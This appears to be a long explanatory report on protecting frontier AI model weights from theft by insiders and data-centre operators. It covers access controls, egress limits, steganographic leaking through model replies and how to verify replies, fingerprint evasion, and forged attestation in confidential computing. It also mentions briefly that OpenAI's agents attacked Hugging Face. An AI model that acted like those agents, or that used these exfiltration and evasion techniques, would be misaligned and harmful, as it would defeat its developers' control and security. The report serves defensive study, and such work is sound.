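When permissions expire automatically, removing access depends less on someone remembering to do it. If access lasts for a few hours at a time, a forgotten account soon can no longer reach the weights. A company can also end access to the weights as soon as an employee gives notice, but only a review of earlier downloads will catch someone who copied the files before resigning.

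### Anthropic's safeguards and the insiders they leave out

Anthropic has described how it uses several of these controls. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its own AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

An employee who needs access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. Employees' computers run only approved programs. Some changes to sensitive code need extra reviews, and Claude helps to review routine ones to limit delays. An AI reviewer costs little and doesn't get tired, but if Claude also wrote the change, it may miss the same flaw in review that it missed when writing the code.

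Anthropic reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles. The SL3 staffing level in RAND's framework is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is more. Anthropic also said it still needed to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

Anthropic puts the most important qualification in a footnote. The standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It does not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access, or anyone whom a foreign state has compromised.

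"Sophisticated" is a misleading word here, because an engineer needs no special skill to meet the definition, only a job that involves the weights. The two-person rule applies to these engineers, so Anthropic had some check on them, but it did not commit to stopping them.

Before 14 May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's record of changes. It called the amendment that widened this exclusion a minor revision, but the change was substantial for insider risk because the standard no longer covered an ordinary disgruntled engineer with access, whom RAND's SL3 should stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, rates the security of frontier AI companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. That rating looks too high for Anthropic's standard as it stood in 2025, at least on insiders.

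Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but that alone would not extend them to the excluded insiders.

For models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, the plan adds what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state. The company would collect logs of all critical development work in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This could make up for the shortage of people with time to read logs. However, it would catch an insider only after the first suspicious step, and whoever controls the search system would have considerable power over everyone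 else.

The industry-wide recommendation is much stronger. At the same level of capability, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access could not use that access to do much more catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. That would address the problem of rank, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone.

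Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap with some passages removed, partly to avoid telling attackers about its current protections. All full-time employees can read the complete version. This lets staff check whether the company is keeping its promises, but it also lets a dishonest employee read the removed passages. For SL4, RAND recommends that developers treat details of how the weights are protected as sensitive and hide some monitoring systems from most employees.

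### Commitments by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

It is harder to tell which insiders OpenAI and Google DeepMind have committed to stopping. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found commitments on weight security in 11 of them, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The OpenAI policy that METR quotes requires "appropriate security controls" during development of any model that reaches the company's "High" capability level.

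A general commitment of this kind can come with a large exclusion, as Anthropic's footnote shows. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a similarly specific definition of which insiders it tries to stop and which it doesn't. Outsiders can identify the gap in Anthropic's 2025 standard because Anthropic described it. They can't check the other two companies for a similar gap, but that doesn't mean those companies' controls are weaker.

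### Slower research

If 50 researchers each made four approval requests a day and each request took a colleague five minutes to check, checking them would take about 17 hours of work a day. Managers would be tempted to speed it up, and hurried checking turns the second person's approval into a formality. Requiring approval for fewer, better-designed requests would probably give more security than requiring it for everything.

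RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would greatly harm productivity, collaboration or workplace culture. RAND thinks good interfaces considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity, because people who can do their work without reading the weights have less reason to ask for access.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that its code-review measures had not significantly slowed its engineers. In February 2026, its *responsible scaling policy v3* added that implementing ASL-3 as a whole had proved feasible. Both are the company's assessments of its own work under a standard that left out the insiders with the most access, so they are weak evidence about how practical it would be to stop those insiders too.

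### Suspicion by nationality

Vetting can easily turn into suspicion of everyone from certain countries. The fear behind it has some basis, because governments do threaten the relatives of people who work abroad. Individual cases can also add to the suspicion. For example, the headline of the Justice Department's announcement about the recorder at OpenAI included the accused engineer's Saudi nationality.

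Nationality is nevertheless a poor guide to who will leak. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working in US intelligence, was an American citizen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of a company's 1,000 employees come from countries that worry its security team, and that they are twice as likely to leak as the others, at 0.2% a year against 0.1%. Each year, 99.8% of the 300 would leak nothing, and the other 700 employees would account for more than half of the expected leaks. A company that watched only the 300 would therefore miss most leaks.

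Suspicion based on nationality could also make coercion more effective, because an employee whose family is under threat will be slower to tell the company. Controls based on an employee's job avoid most of this problem. If everyone who can reach the weights needs a second approval and faces the same screening, the company doesn't have to guess which nationalities pose a risk.

### The OpenAI dismissals and safety reporting

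Rules that stop employees from passing on secrets can also discourage them from passing on warnings. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of the two an employee has passed on, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports on 2 October that the company had dismissed three employees and that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

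A week later, both sides had made public statements. In the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and argued that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not give further details of what they had done.

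The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The three wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made staff less willing to disagree openly about safety. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

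Chan's account doesn't suggest that anyone took model weights, and it doesn't establish who is right. An employee with a legitimate reason to talk to an outside evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively against people who annoy it. To judge the dispute, an outsider would need to know what information the researchers shared and what permission they had.

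Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could make other employees wary of dealing with evaluators. They now know that a mistake can get them fired, but they can't tell from the public explanation what the mistake was. Clear written rules would reduce the problem. They could list what staff may share with a named evaluator and designate someone to approve anything else in advance. A protected way to raise concerns would help too. In March 2026 Anthropic updated its policy against retaliation, adding reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something breaches its safety policy. Such a policy is hard to judge from outside until somebody relies on it in a serious dispute.

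Security also suffers when employees are afraid to report problems. RAND's SL3 measures rely on employees to report suspicious colleagues and weaknesses in the defences. RAND wants staff to be able to report a lost device without blame, but it also suggests warning them that the company will aggressively prosecute tampering with sensitive files, even when it results from negligence.

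## Slowing and detecting a copy on its way out

An insider who gets past the access controls still has to move the weights somewhere else. The time this takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 in the formula converts bytes to bits, because network speeds are measured in bits per second. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for Kimi K3, a 1.56-terabyte download.

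| Speed | One terabyte | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days |

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) explain why these differences matter in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A transfer that takes minutes is over before anyone can respond, but the security team has a chance to stop one that takes days or weeks. A transfer that takes months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth stealing. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabit per second takes about 93 days, which is how far the best open-weight model trailed the leading ones in early December 2026. A thief copying a leading model of that size at that speed would therefore finish at about the time when anyone could download an equally good one.

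### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. The size of the weights then helps protect them, because a cap that ordinary traffic rarely reaches could still make a terabyte file take months to copy out.

Egress limits work best on inference servers that send only text. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a user who gets ten pages of text a day receives about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, one account would need more than 90,000 years to receive a terabyte. A developer could therefore set a generous cap for each customer and still make it practically impossible to copy the weights through a single account.

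Images, voice and video need much higher caps than text. On the same estimates, one image a day multiplies a user's data by about 50. Adding half an hour of voice brings it to about 1,000 times the text-only amount, and half an hour of video to nearly 40,000 times. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the ones that send finished speech or video to users. The connection to the machines holding the weights can then stay low-bandwidth.

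Even if the service sends only text, its total output is large. If 100 million people each received 30 kilobytes a day, the service would send 3 terabytes a day, enough for three copies of a one-terabyte model. A cap on total output would have to allow that much, so it couldn't stop a thief who spread the copy over many accounts.

Rinberg and colleagues also recommend blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming request. This stops a program on the server from sending data unprompted, though an accomplice posing as a customer can still supply the requests. They report that Anthropic, where one of them works, uses egress limits.

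Training clusters are harder to protect with a bandwidth cap because engineers have good reasons to move whole checkpoints. Moving a terabyte to another cluster within an hour takes about 2.2 gigabits per second, and a cap that allows this would also let a thief copy a terabyte within an hour. A developer can instead restrict where the files go, for example by allowing large transfers only to approved machines and requiring a second person's approval for a new destination.

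Egress limits are weaker than the formula suggests. Brown and colleagues found that thieves could make usable copies much smaller than the original weights. The limits also fail if a thief can already reach an encrypted backup on a less protected system, because then only the key has to leave the main system. A typical key is 32 bytes, too small for any practical cap to stop, so the developer needs to keep keys in hardware that doesn't release them. The same problem applies to the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied, since a few valuable lines of code are far too small for a size-based limit to stop.

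### Checking replies for hidden data

Someone who controls an inference server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies, a technique known as steganography, and an accomplice could collect them as a customer. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable wording catch crude attempts, but a careful thief can make the text look natural. Rinberg and colleagues therefore proposed checking whether the model would really have written the reply.

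Their method relies on how language models generate text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The random choice depends on a seed, a number that always produces the same series of random-looking values. The same model given the same question and seed should therefore produce the same reply.

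The developer logs each question, reply and seed. A separate, isolated machine then takes a random sample from the log and recalculates which token the model should have picked at each position. If the server changed some tokens to carry hidden data, those tokens will usually not match the recalculated ones.

Honest replies don't match perfectly either, because computers round numbers and the order in which a busy server adds them can change the result slightly. In the experiments, this left the next token in doubt at about 2% of positions. The checking machine has to accept any token that rounding differences could plausibly have produced, so a thief can hide data by choosing among the acceptable tokens.

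The amount of hidden data is limited, however. If the machine accepts *k* different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, so a position with one acceptable token carries nothing and a position with two carries at most one bit. Adding these limits across all positions gives a ceiling on the hidden data, whatever encoding the thief uses.

For example, an unchecked token can carry about 16 bits, so a 500-token reply could hide up to 8,000 bits. If the check allowed two possible tokens at 2% of the positions and only one everywhere else, the same reply could hide only 10 bits. The limit in the experiments was higher, at just under 0.5% of the unchecked amount, or about 40 bits for a reply of this length.

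Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The 0.5% figure is for the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and corresponds to a slowdown of more than 200 times. If a service sent a terabyte of replies a day, stealing a one-terabyte model through them would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

At that setting, the check wrongly flagged about 0.01% of honest tokens, or one in 10,000. (The paper's abstract omits the percent sign, which makes the rate look like 1%.) At that rate, about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm, so a developer would have to look for repeated flags from the same customer or server. The researchers leave open how best to combine the flags.

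Checking replies takes less machine time than writing them because the machine can process a finished reply in one pass instead of producing it token by token. It also doesn't need to check every reply. If 1% of replies carried hidden data, a random sample of about 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

The results hold even if the attacker completely controls the inference server and can send any questions from outside. But they depend on demanding assumptions. The log, the checking machine and the random selection must all be trustworthy, and the attacker must have no other way to send signals, such as varying the delay before each reply. An engineer who can edit the log could replace a doctored reply with a genuine one before anybody checks it, so the people who run the inference servers shouldn't also run the log.

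It is also uncertain how well the method would work on a large commercial service. The researchers sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, and the replies split at about 5% of the points where they could have. When they ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on their own machines, the replies split at only 0.2% of those points. More variation between honest replies gives a thief more room to hide data. The largest model tested was also only about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

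### A terabyte in a pocket

All of this concerns data leaving over a network. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and uploads through a developer's laptop, and Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker isn't a physical insider and can't use a USB drive. These assumptions make sense for studying remote attacks, but they leave out the simplest method open to an employee.

A terabyte fits on a pocket drive, or even on some memory cards the size of a fingernail. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second USB connection takes 13 minutes, the same as over a fast network. The egress limit has no effect because the data never crosses the connection it covers.

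The most effective defence is to keep complete copies off machines that people can carry or easily plug things into. Not every developer had done this by May 2025. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, said weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Keeping weights on laptops falls short even of SL2. She estimated informally that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

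RAND recommends blocking unapproved USB devices. On machines that hold weights, the block works better if the machine also reports each attempt, because otherwise the security team gets no warning and the employee can try another machine. Administrators can reverse a software setting, so removing or physically blocking the ports gives stronger protection against them.

These controls also help with honest mistakes. People often plug in a drive they have found to see what is on it. RAND cites malware that got into the US Department of Defense in 2008 from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East.

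Disks inside the servers fail regularly, so a technician carrying one out of the building may look normal. RAND describes discarded storage that nobody has wiped or destroyed as an easy, low-risk opportunity for a thief. A developer can encrypt every disk, record its serial number and have two people watch its destruction on site. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key, but ordinary disk encryption doesn't protect the weights while a chip is using them.

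Visitors can get close to the machines too. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners installed devices that recorded keystrokes at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. Escorting cleaners and repair staff reduces this risk. Searching people on the way out may catch a portable drive but could easily miss a memory card, so a developer shouldn't rely on searches to make up for leaving ports enabled.

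RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes much stricter, purpose-built SL5 sites. They would divide the system into isolated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Few people could enter, and the software would stay fixed. RAND now thinks developers could build such sites with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. But it recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. The sites would also only run finished models, so the copies used in training and research would still need protection elsewhere.

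### Noticing the copying

Slowing a copy down helps mainly by giving somebody time to notice. In Brown and colleagues' formula, if the chance of detection is *p* each day and copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

| Daily chance of detection | Unnoticed after 1 day | After 93 days | After 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 91% | 82% |
| 1% | 99% | 39% | 13% |

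With the 0.1% that Brown and colleagues assumed, even a 200-day theft would usually succeed. An egress limit therefore adds little chance of catching the thief unless the monitoring is reasonably good. The formula may also overstate that chance because it treats each day as a new opportunity to detect the theft. Monitoring software that misses a method of copying on the first day will probably keep missing it.

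Access logs are the obvious place to look for copying, but the amount of data an account reads is a poor signal by itself because an inference server reads the entire model whenever it restarts. Comparing each large read with the jobs that should be running is more useful. A full read with no matching job should trigger an immediate alert, as should a new storage device on a machine that holds weights. A daily review might interrupt a copy that takes 22 hours, but it would come too late to stop one that takes 13 minutes.

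A decoy file gives a clearer signal. It looks like a set of valuable weights, but no employee or program has any reason to open it, so anyone who does is worth investigating. The developer could use an old, weak model as the decoy, since its size and format would be realistic and its theft would do little harm. Backup and virus-scanning programs open files automatically, so the security team would have to exclude them or deal with constant false alarms.

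Decoys are most likely to catch people searching through storage they don't know well, such as an outsider using a stolen login or an employee from another team. An engineer who loads the real model every day knows where it is and doesn't need to open anything else. Decoys also stop working once staff know which files are decoys. No published test appears to have measured how often decoys catch people trying to steal model weights, so a developer should treat them as a cheap extra alarm.

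### Recognising a stolen model

If the copy gets out anyway, the owner may need to prove where a suspicious model came from. A fingerprint, which is a feature that identifies a model, can help. Some fingerprints occur naturally in the weights, and others are secret marks that the owner adds. A useful fingerprint has to survive further training, because a thief will probably retrain the model, if only to change its behaviour.

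Natural fingerprints survive very well when the owner can examine the suspect model's weights. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a method on 60 pairs in which one model came from the other and 90 pairs of unrelated models, and it separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones without error. The method still worked on a model that had gone through 5.5 trillion tokens of further training, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

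The method has to recognize a copy even if someone has disguised it or trained it further. Someone can reorder a model's numbers, flip some of their signs or rotate tables of them in ways that change the file completely but leave the model's answers almost the same. Zeng and colleagues first compare the tables that represent each word, which reveals any reordering and sign changes. They then reverse those changes and compare tables from each layer, using a measure of similarity that rotation and rescaling don't affect. The final score is the average over the layers.

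Descendants of two widely used Llama 2 models scored between 96.6% and 99.99% similarity to them, while unrelated models scored below 1%. The highest score among the 90 unrelated pairs was 1.5%. An older method, REEF, gave some unrelated pairs more than 95%, which could lead to a false accusation of theft. At a threshold that allowed 1% false matches, REEF recognised only 30% of the related pairs, and another older method, HuRef, recognised 87%.

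Finding no false matches among 90 unrelated pairs is still compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The wide gap between the scores of related and unrelated pairs makes errors much less likely than that, though the gap narrowed greatly for a Llama 3 model that its makers had cut down to about an eighth of its original size.

Other tests of natural fingerprints also gave good results. *Independence Tests for Language Models* detected all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, including some after long further training, but it did so with the simpler version of its test, which can't withstand deliberate evasion. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that its fingerprint stayed stable after fine-tuning, compression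 and the removal of some weights. *SeedPrints* uses slight biases left by the random numbers from which training starts. These biases last throughout training, so they might help identify a model that a thief developed from an early checkpoint.

All of these methods are well suited to a public leak, where anyone can download the suspect model's weights. If a rival ran a stolen model on its own servers, the owner would see only the model's replies. To prepare for that case, the owner can train the model in advance to give unusual answers to secret questions, then later ask the suspect model those questions.

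Such marks usually survive ordinary further training. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) took ten marked versions of each test model and fine-tuned them on other data. Nearly all the versions with 3 billion or 7 billion parameters kept their marks, and slightly fewer of the smallest ones did. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) put 24,576 secret question-and-answer pairs into one 8-billion-parameter model, and these also persisted after fine-tuning.

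Fingerprinting is much less reliable when the host deliberately tries to evade it. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods against a host that altered or filtered the model's replies to hide its origin. Eight methods failed completely, one failed on 94% of the test questions and the last on 65%, while ordinary users still got useful answers. Three of the researchers had helped design one of the eight, the method behind the 24,576 pairs.

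Newer methods may do better. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) used patterns of meaning in the replies instead of fixed answers, and identified marked models in all 57 tests, including some with active attacks. It did not falsely flag any of the three unmarked models, but three is far too few to estimate the risk of a false accusation. Researchers tend to choose the tests for their own methods, which makes the results hard to compare. *SoK* (2025) tried to address this with a common benchmark of 149 models and 13 kinds of later modification.

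Fingerprinting has helped settle one public dispute. In 2024, outsiders used Llama3-V's replies to show that its makers had derived it from another open model without crediting that model's developers, and the makers withdrew it. But fingerprinting works only if someone suspects a particular model and can query it, so it wouldn't help the owner if a government used stolen weights only on secret machines.

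### Tracing whose copy leaked

To find out who leaked the weights, the developer has to mark each copy differently. Brown and colleagues tested a mark that can record when and where a copy was made. They encoded a 128-bit message through tiny changes to randomly chosen numbers in one layer of a model. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read the full message after further training.

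That training used only 1.2 million tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion in Zeng and colleagues' hardest case. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove the mark. The mark is therefore promising for tracing a careless leaker, but there is little evidence that it would work against a determined one.

Individual marks suit partners and customers, who each receive their own file. Mistral's leaked model was a watermarked copy, though the company didn't say whether the mark led it to the customer responsible. Employees usually share one central copy, so a mark in it can't show which of them leaked it. The developer would need software that adds a new mark whenever someone exports the weights, and an administrator could bypass that software by copying the files directly from the disk.

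Two people with differently marked copies could also compare them to find the marks. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues cite resistance to such collusion as one reason to put thousands of fingerprints in a model. Even an intact mark identifies only the copy, so investigators would still need other evidence that its holder leaked it.

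## Protecting weights in data centres run by another company

A developer that rents a data centre puts its weights on machines that another company owns, repairs and can reprogram. That company's technicians and administrators count as insiders, but the developer doesn't employ them. It usually can't vet or dismiss them, and its two-person rules don't apply to them.

Encrypting the weights on disk and in transit protects them only partly, because a chip needs the unencrypted weights to run the model. Ordinary software decrypts them into memory when the service starts and keeps them there while it runs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the host software, another tenant or someone with physical access could then read them, given enough privileges.

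Existing methods for calculating directly with encrypted numbers would avoid the problem, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times. At that rate, a reply that normally takes one second would take almost three hours.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is the practical alternative. The hardware keeps the weights encrypted wherever the landlord's software could read them, and it proves to their owner what software is running. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, describes the design for one widely used accelerator. With details that vary by chip, the process goes like this:

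1. The owner encrypts the weights before sending them to the data centre and keeps the key somewhere else.
2. When the machine starts, the accelerator checks that its built-in software carries the manufacturer's signature. It won't run anything else.
3. The main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off area for the owner's software. It encrypts this area's memory with keys that the landlord's operating system never holds.
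4. The processor and the accelerator each produce a signed report of what they are running, a step called attestation. The signatures trace back to the chips' manufacturers.
5. The owner's key server compares the reports with a list of approved software. If they match, it sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the short trip to the accelerator, which decrypts them internally and runs the model.

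The data centre operator's administrators can still switch the machine off, but they can't read the weights out of its memory by ordinary means. If they load different software, the machine's report of what it is running changes, and the owner of the weights withholds the decryption key.

Confidential computing does little to protect the weights from the developer's own insiders. An engineer who can add a program to the approved list, or who runs the key server, can get at the weights while every attestation report looks correct. The developer also still has to limit how much data leaves in the model's replies.

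The owner also has to trust the chipmakers, whose work is hard to check. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM and Ohio State University, pointed to proprietary components and undocumented functions in NVIDIA's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reconstructs the design from incomplete disclosures. The researchers could experiment on some parts but only speculate about others.

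The protection depends on the hardware's age. Chrapek and colleagues noted that NVIDIA's H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other accelerators. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that a physical attack could expose traffic on those links in one operating mode, but added that suitable monitoring equipment might be difficult to obtain. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation can encrypt the links.

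### What it costs in speed

Chrapek and colleagues measured the slowdown on the H100, and Asad and Grunseid measured it on the B200, a Blackwell accelerator.

| Accelerators | Task | Speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Answering users | 4–8% |
| Four B200s, tuned software | Answering users | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, tuned software | Answering users | About 3% |
| One B200, standard software | Answering users | 34–39% |
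| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable loss of speed comes from small delays in the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command. In one test, each step of writing a reply took about 185 commands, so the delays added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.51, and output speed fell by a third. Software that records the commands in advance and sends them together removes most of this delay.

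In the 34–39% case, the accelerator also sat idle after each step while the software copied the result back. A modified version of the software let copying and calculation overlap again, and the loss on a single accelerator fell to around 1% in most tests. Training is harder to speed up because the accelerators constantly exchange data, and encrypting that traffic accounts for the whole loss.

The 3% loss for eight accelerators assumes replies of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. With replies of 256 tokens, under 200 words, the same system lost about 14%. A service that mostly gives short answers could therefore lose considerably more than 3%, while one that runs agents or writes long reports might not.

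Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in a low figure. They also tested only one machine with eight accelerators and didn't measure traffic between machines. Kimi K3 would need eight such machines, because its recommended minimum is 64 accelerators. Chrapek and colleagues reported that rented H100 machines in confidential mode could exchange only 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 normally. The slowdown for the largest models is therefore uncertain, but it is probably acceptable for many services that fit on one machine.

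### What the physical attacks showed

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three require someone to open the server and attach a device to it. This has become surprisingly cheap. KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, says its device costs less than €50. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the *TEE.fail* device for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that similar equipment would cost about $170,000.

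TEE.fail matters most to a tenant because it undermines attestation. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its reports, which let them sign false ones. They could also present a genuine report from an NVIDIA accelerator in another computer as if it came from their own machine. A tenant who relied on these reports could send the key for its weights to an unprotected machine.

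The manufacturers mostly replied that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) said they were outside the scope of its memory encryption. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no fix. NVIDIA recommended physical controls alongside the technical ones, in a statement quoted in Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025). An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of the hardware.

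Selling a product that stops only remote attackers is reasonable if customers know this, but many apparently didn't. Goodin counted more than a dozen organisations whose assurances about the technology were confusing, misleading or false. A later update won't protect these customers either. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in its existing processors through software.

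On existing machines, the owner of the weights can require proof that a server is in a secure data centre, or release keys only to individual processors it knows are in safe places. Both measures help against an outsider who falsely claims to run a secure data centre. They help much less against the company that does run the data centre, because a location check only confirms that the server is in the building where that company's staff work.

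The TEE.fail attack requires both physical access to the machine and control of the host's operating system. An outside thief would struggle to get both, but the company that runs the data centre may already have them. Confidential computing therefore protects weights well against that company's remote administrators, but poorly against a technician at the machine unless someone else is watching.

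### The Colossus leases

SpaceX's Colossus data centres are an important case because SpaceX, the landlord, makes a competing model. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA accelerators. Bloomberg reported that delays in the connections to other sites and a mixture of chip generations had made the site hard for SpaceX to use for Grok (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

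Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the financial newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In its prospectus of 12 June, SpaceX reported that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 accelerators across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In its filing of 26 October, Anthropic reported amended agreements worth up to $120.5 billion, under which it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

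Colossus 2 thus has at least one outside tenant. If Colossus 1 still accounted for 220,000 of the accelerators in the June figure, Anthropic was renting roughly 105,000 at Colossus 2. SpaceX presumably uses part of the site for Grok. At Colossus 1, Anthropic could in principle treat the whole building as its own. Weights are harder to protect at a shared site, where tenants' machines and networks must be kept separate from each other and from the landlord's. Neither company appears to have said publicly what separates them at Colossus 2.

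Claude's weights have almost certainly been at Colossus. Techopedia quoted Anthropic's Tom Brown as saying the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days, and inference requires a complete copy of the weights on the machines that run it.

SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026). Reflection, a smaller American AI developer, is reportedly another customer. No security terms for Google's or Reflection's lease appear to be public, and it is unclear which Colossus site either company uses or whether they keep any weights there.

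The security terms of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are missing from the public record because SpaceX did not file the full text. In May the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the contracts. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend, since either side could leave on 90 days' notice and other customers would want the capacity. It described their price and length instead, so investors cannot see who may open the servers Anthropic uses.

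Neither company appears to have said whether Claude runs in confidential mode at Colossus. Colossus 1 has a mixture of chips, so some machines may offer better protection than others. At $3.1 billion a month, a 3% slowdown from confidential mode would waste about $93 million of capacity every month, and a 35% slowdown would waste more than $1 billion. Anthropic would therefore have good reason to tune its software before switching the protection on.

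### What a tenant has to establish

A tenant's security team would need answers to at least five questions before putting valuable weights in somebody else's building.

| Question | A reassuring answer | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys? | The tenant, on its own hardware at another site | Someone forges an attestation report |
| Who enters the halls? | Named people, in pairs and on camera | The landlord controls both the list and the cameras |
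| Who maintains the machines? | Technicians whom the tenant's staff accompany | An urgent repair at night becomes an exception |
| Who sees the logs? | The tenant receives its own copy immediately | The logs record software but not an open server case |
| What does the contract say about breaches? | Prompt notice, inspections and a right to leave | The landlord doesn't notice the breach or doesn't admit it |

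For Colossus, none of the answers appears to be public. Anthropic may have negotiated excellent terms, and it would have good reasons not to publish details of its guards and cameras. But outsiders can't give either company credit for controls it hasn't described.

Encryption keys deserve the most attention because they determine what the data centre operator's remote staff can do. If the operator runs the key server or keeps a spare copy of the keys for emergencies, encryption protects the weights only from third parties. The developer should also find out how a machine gets its key when it restarts overnight. If one of the operator's technicians types it in, the developer doesn't really control the key.

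Maintenance matters more in a building with hundreds of thousands of accelerators because some of them are always broken. If 1% of 220,000 accelerators needed attention in a year, technicians would make about six repairs a day, and each repair would give somebody a legitimate reason to open a server. A tenant could post its own staff in the halls, seal the server cases and withdraw the keys from any machine before a repair. It should check the hardware before trusting the machine again, because a technician could leave a device behind.

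The landlord needs some logs for its own work, such as those of power use, temperature and network traffic. These can't reveal the weights, but they may show when a tenant starts a large training run. The tenant needs the landlord's door, camera and repair records because its own software can't record who has been near the machines.

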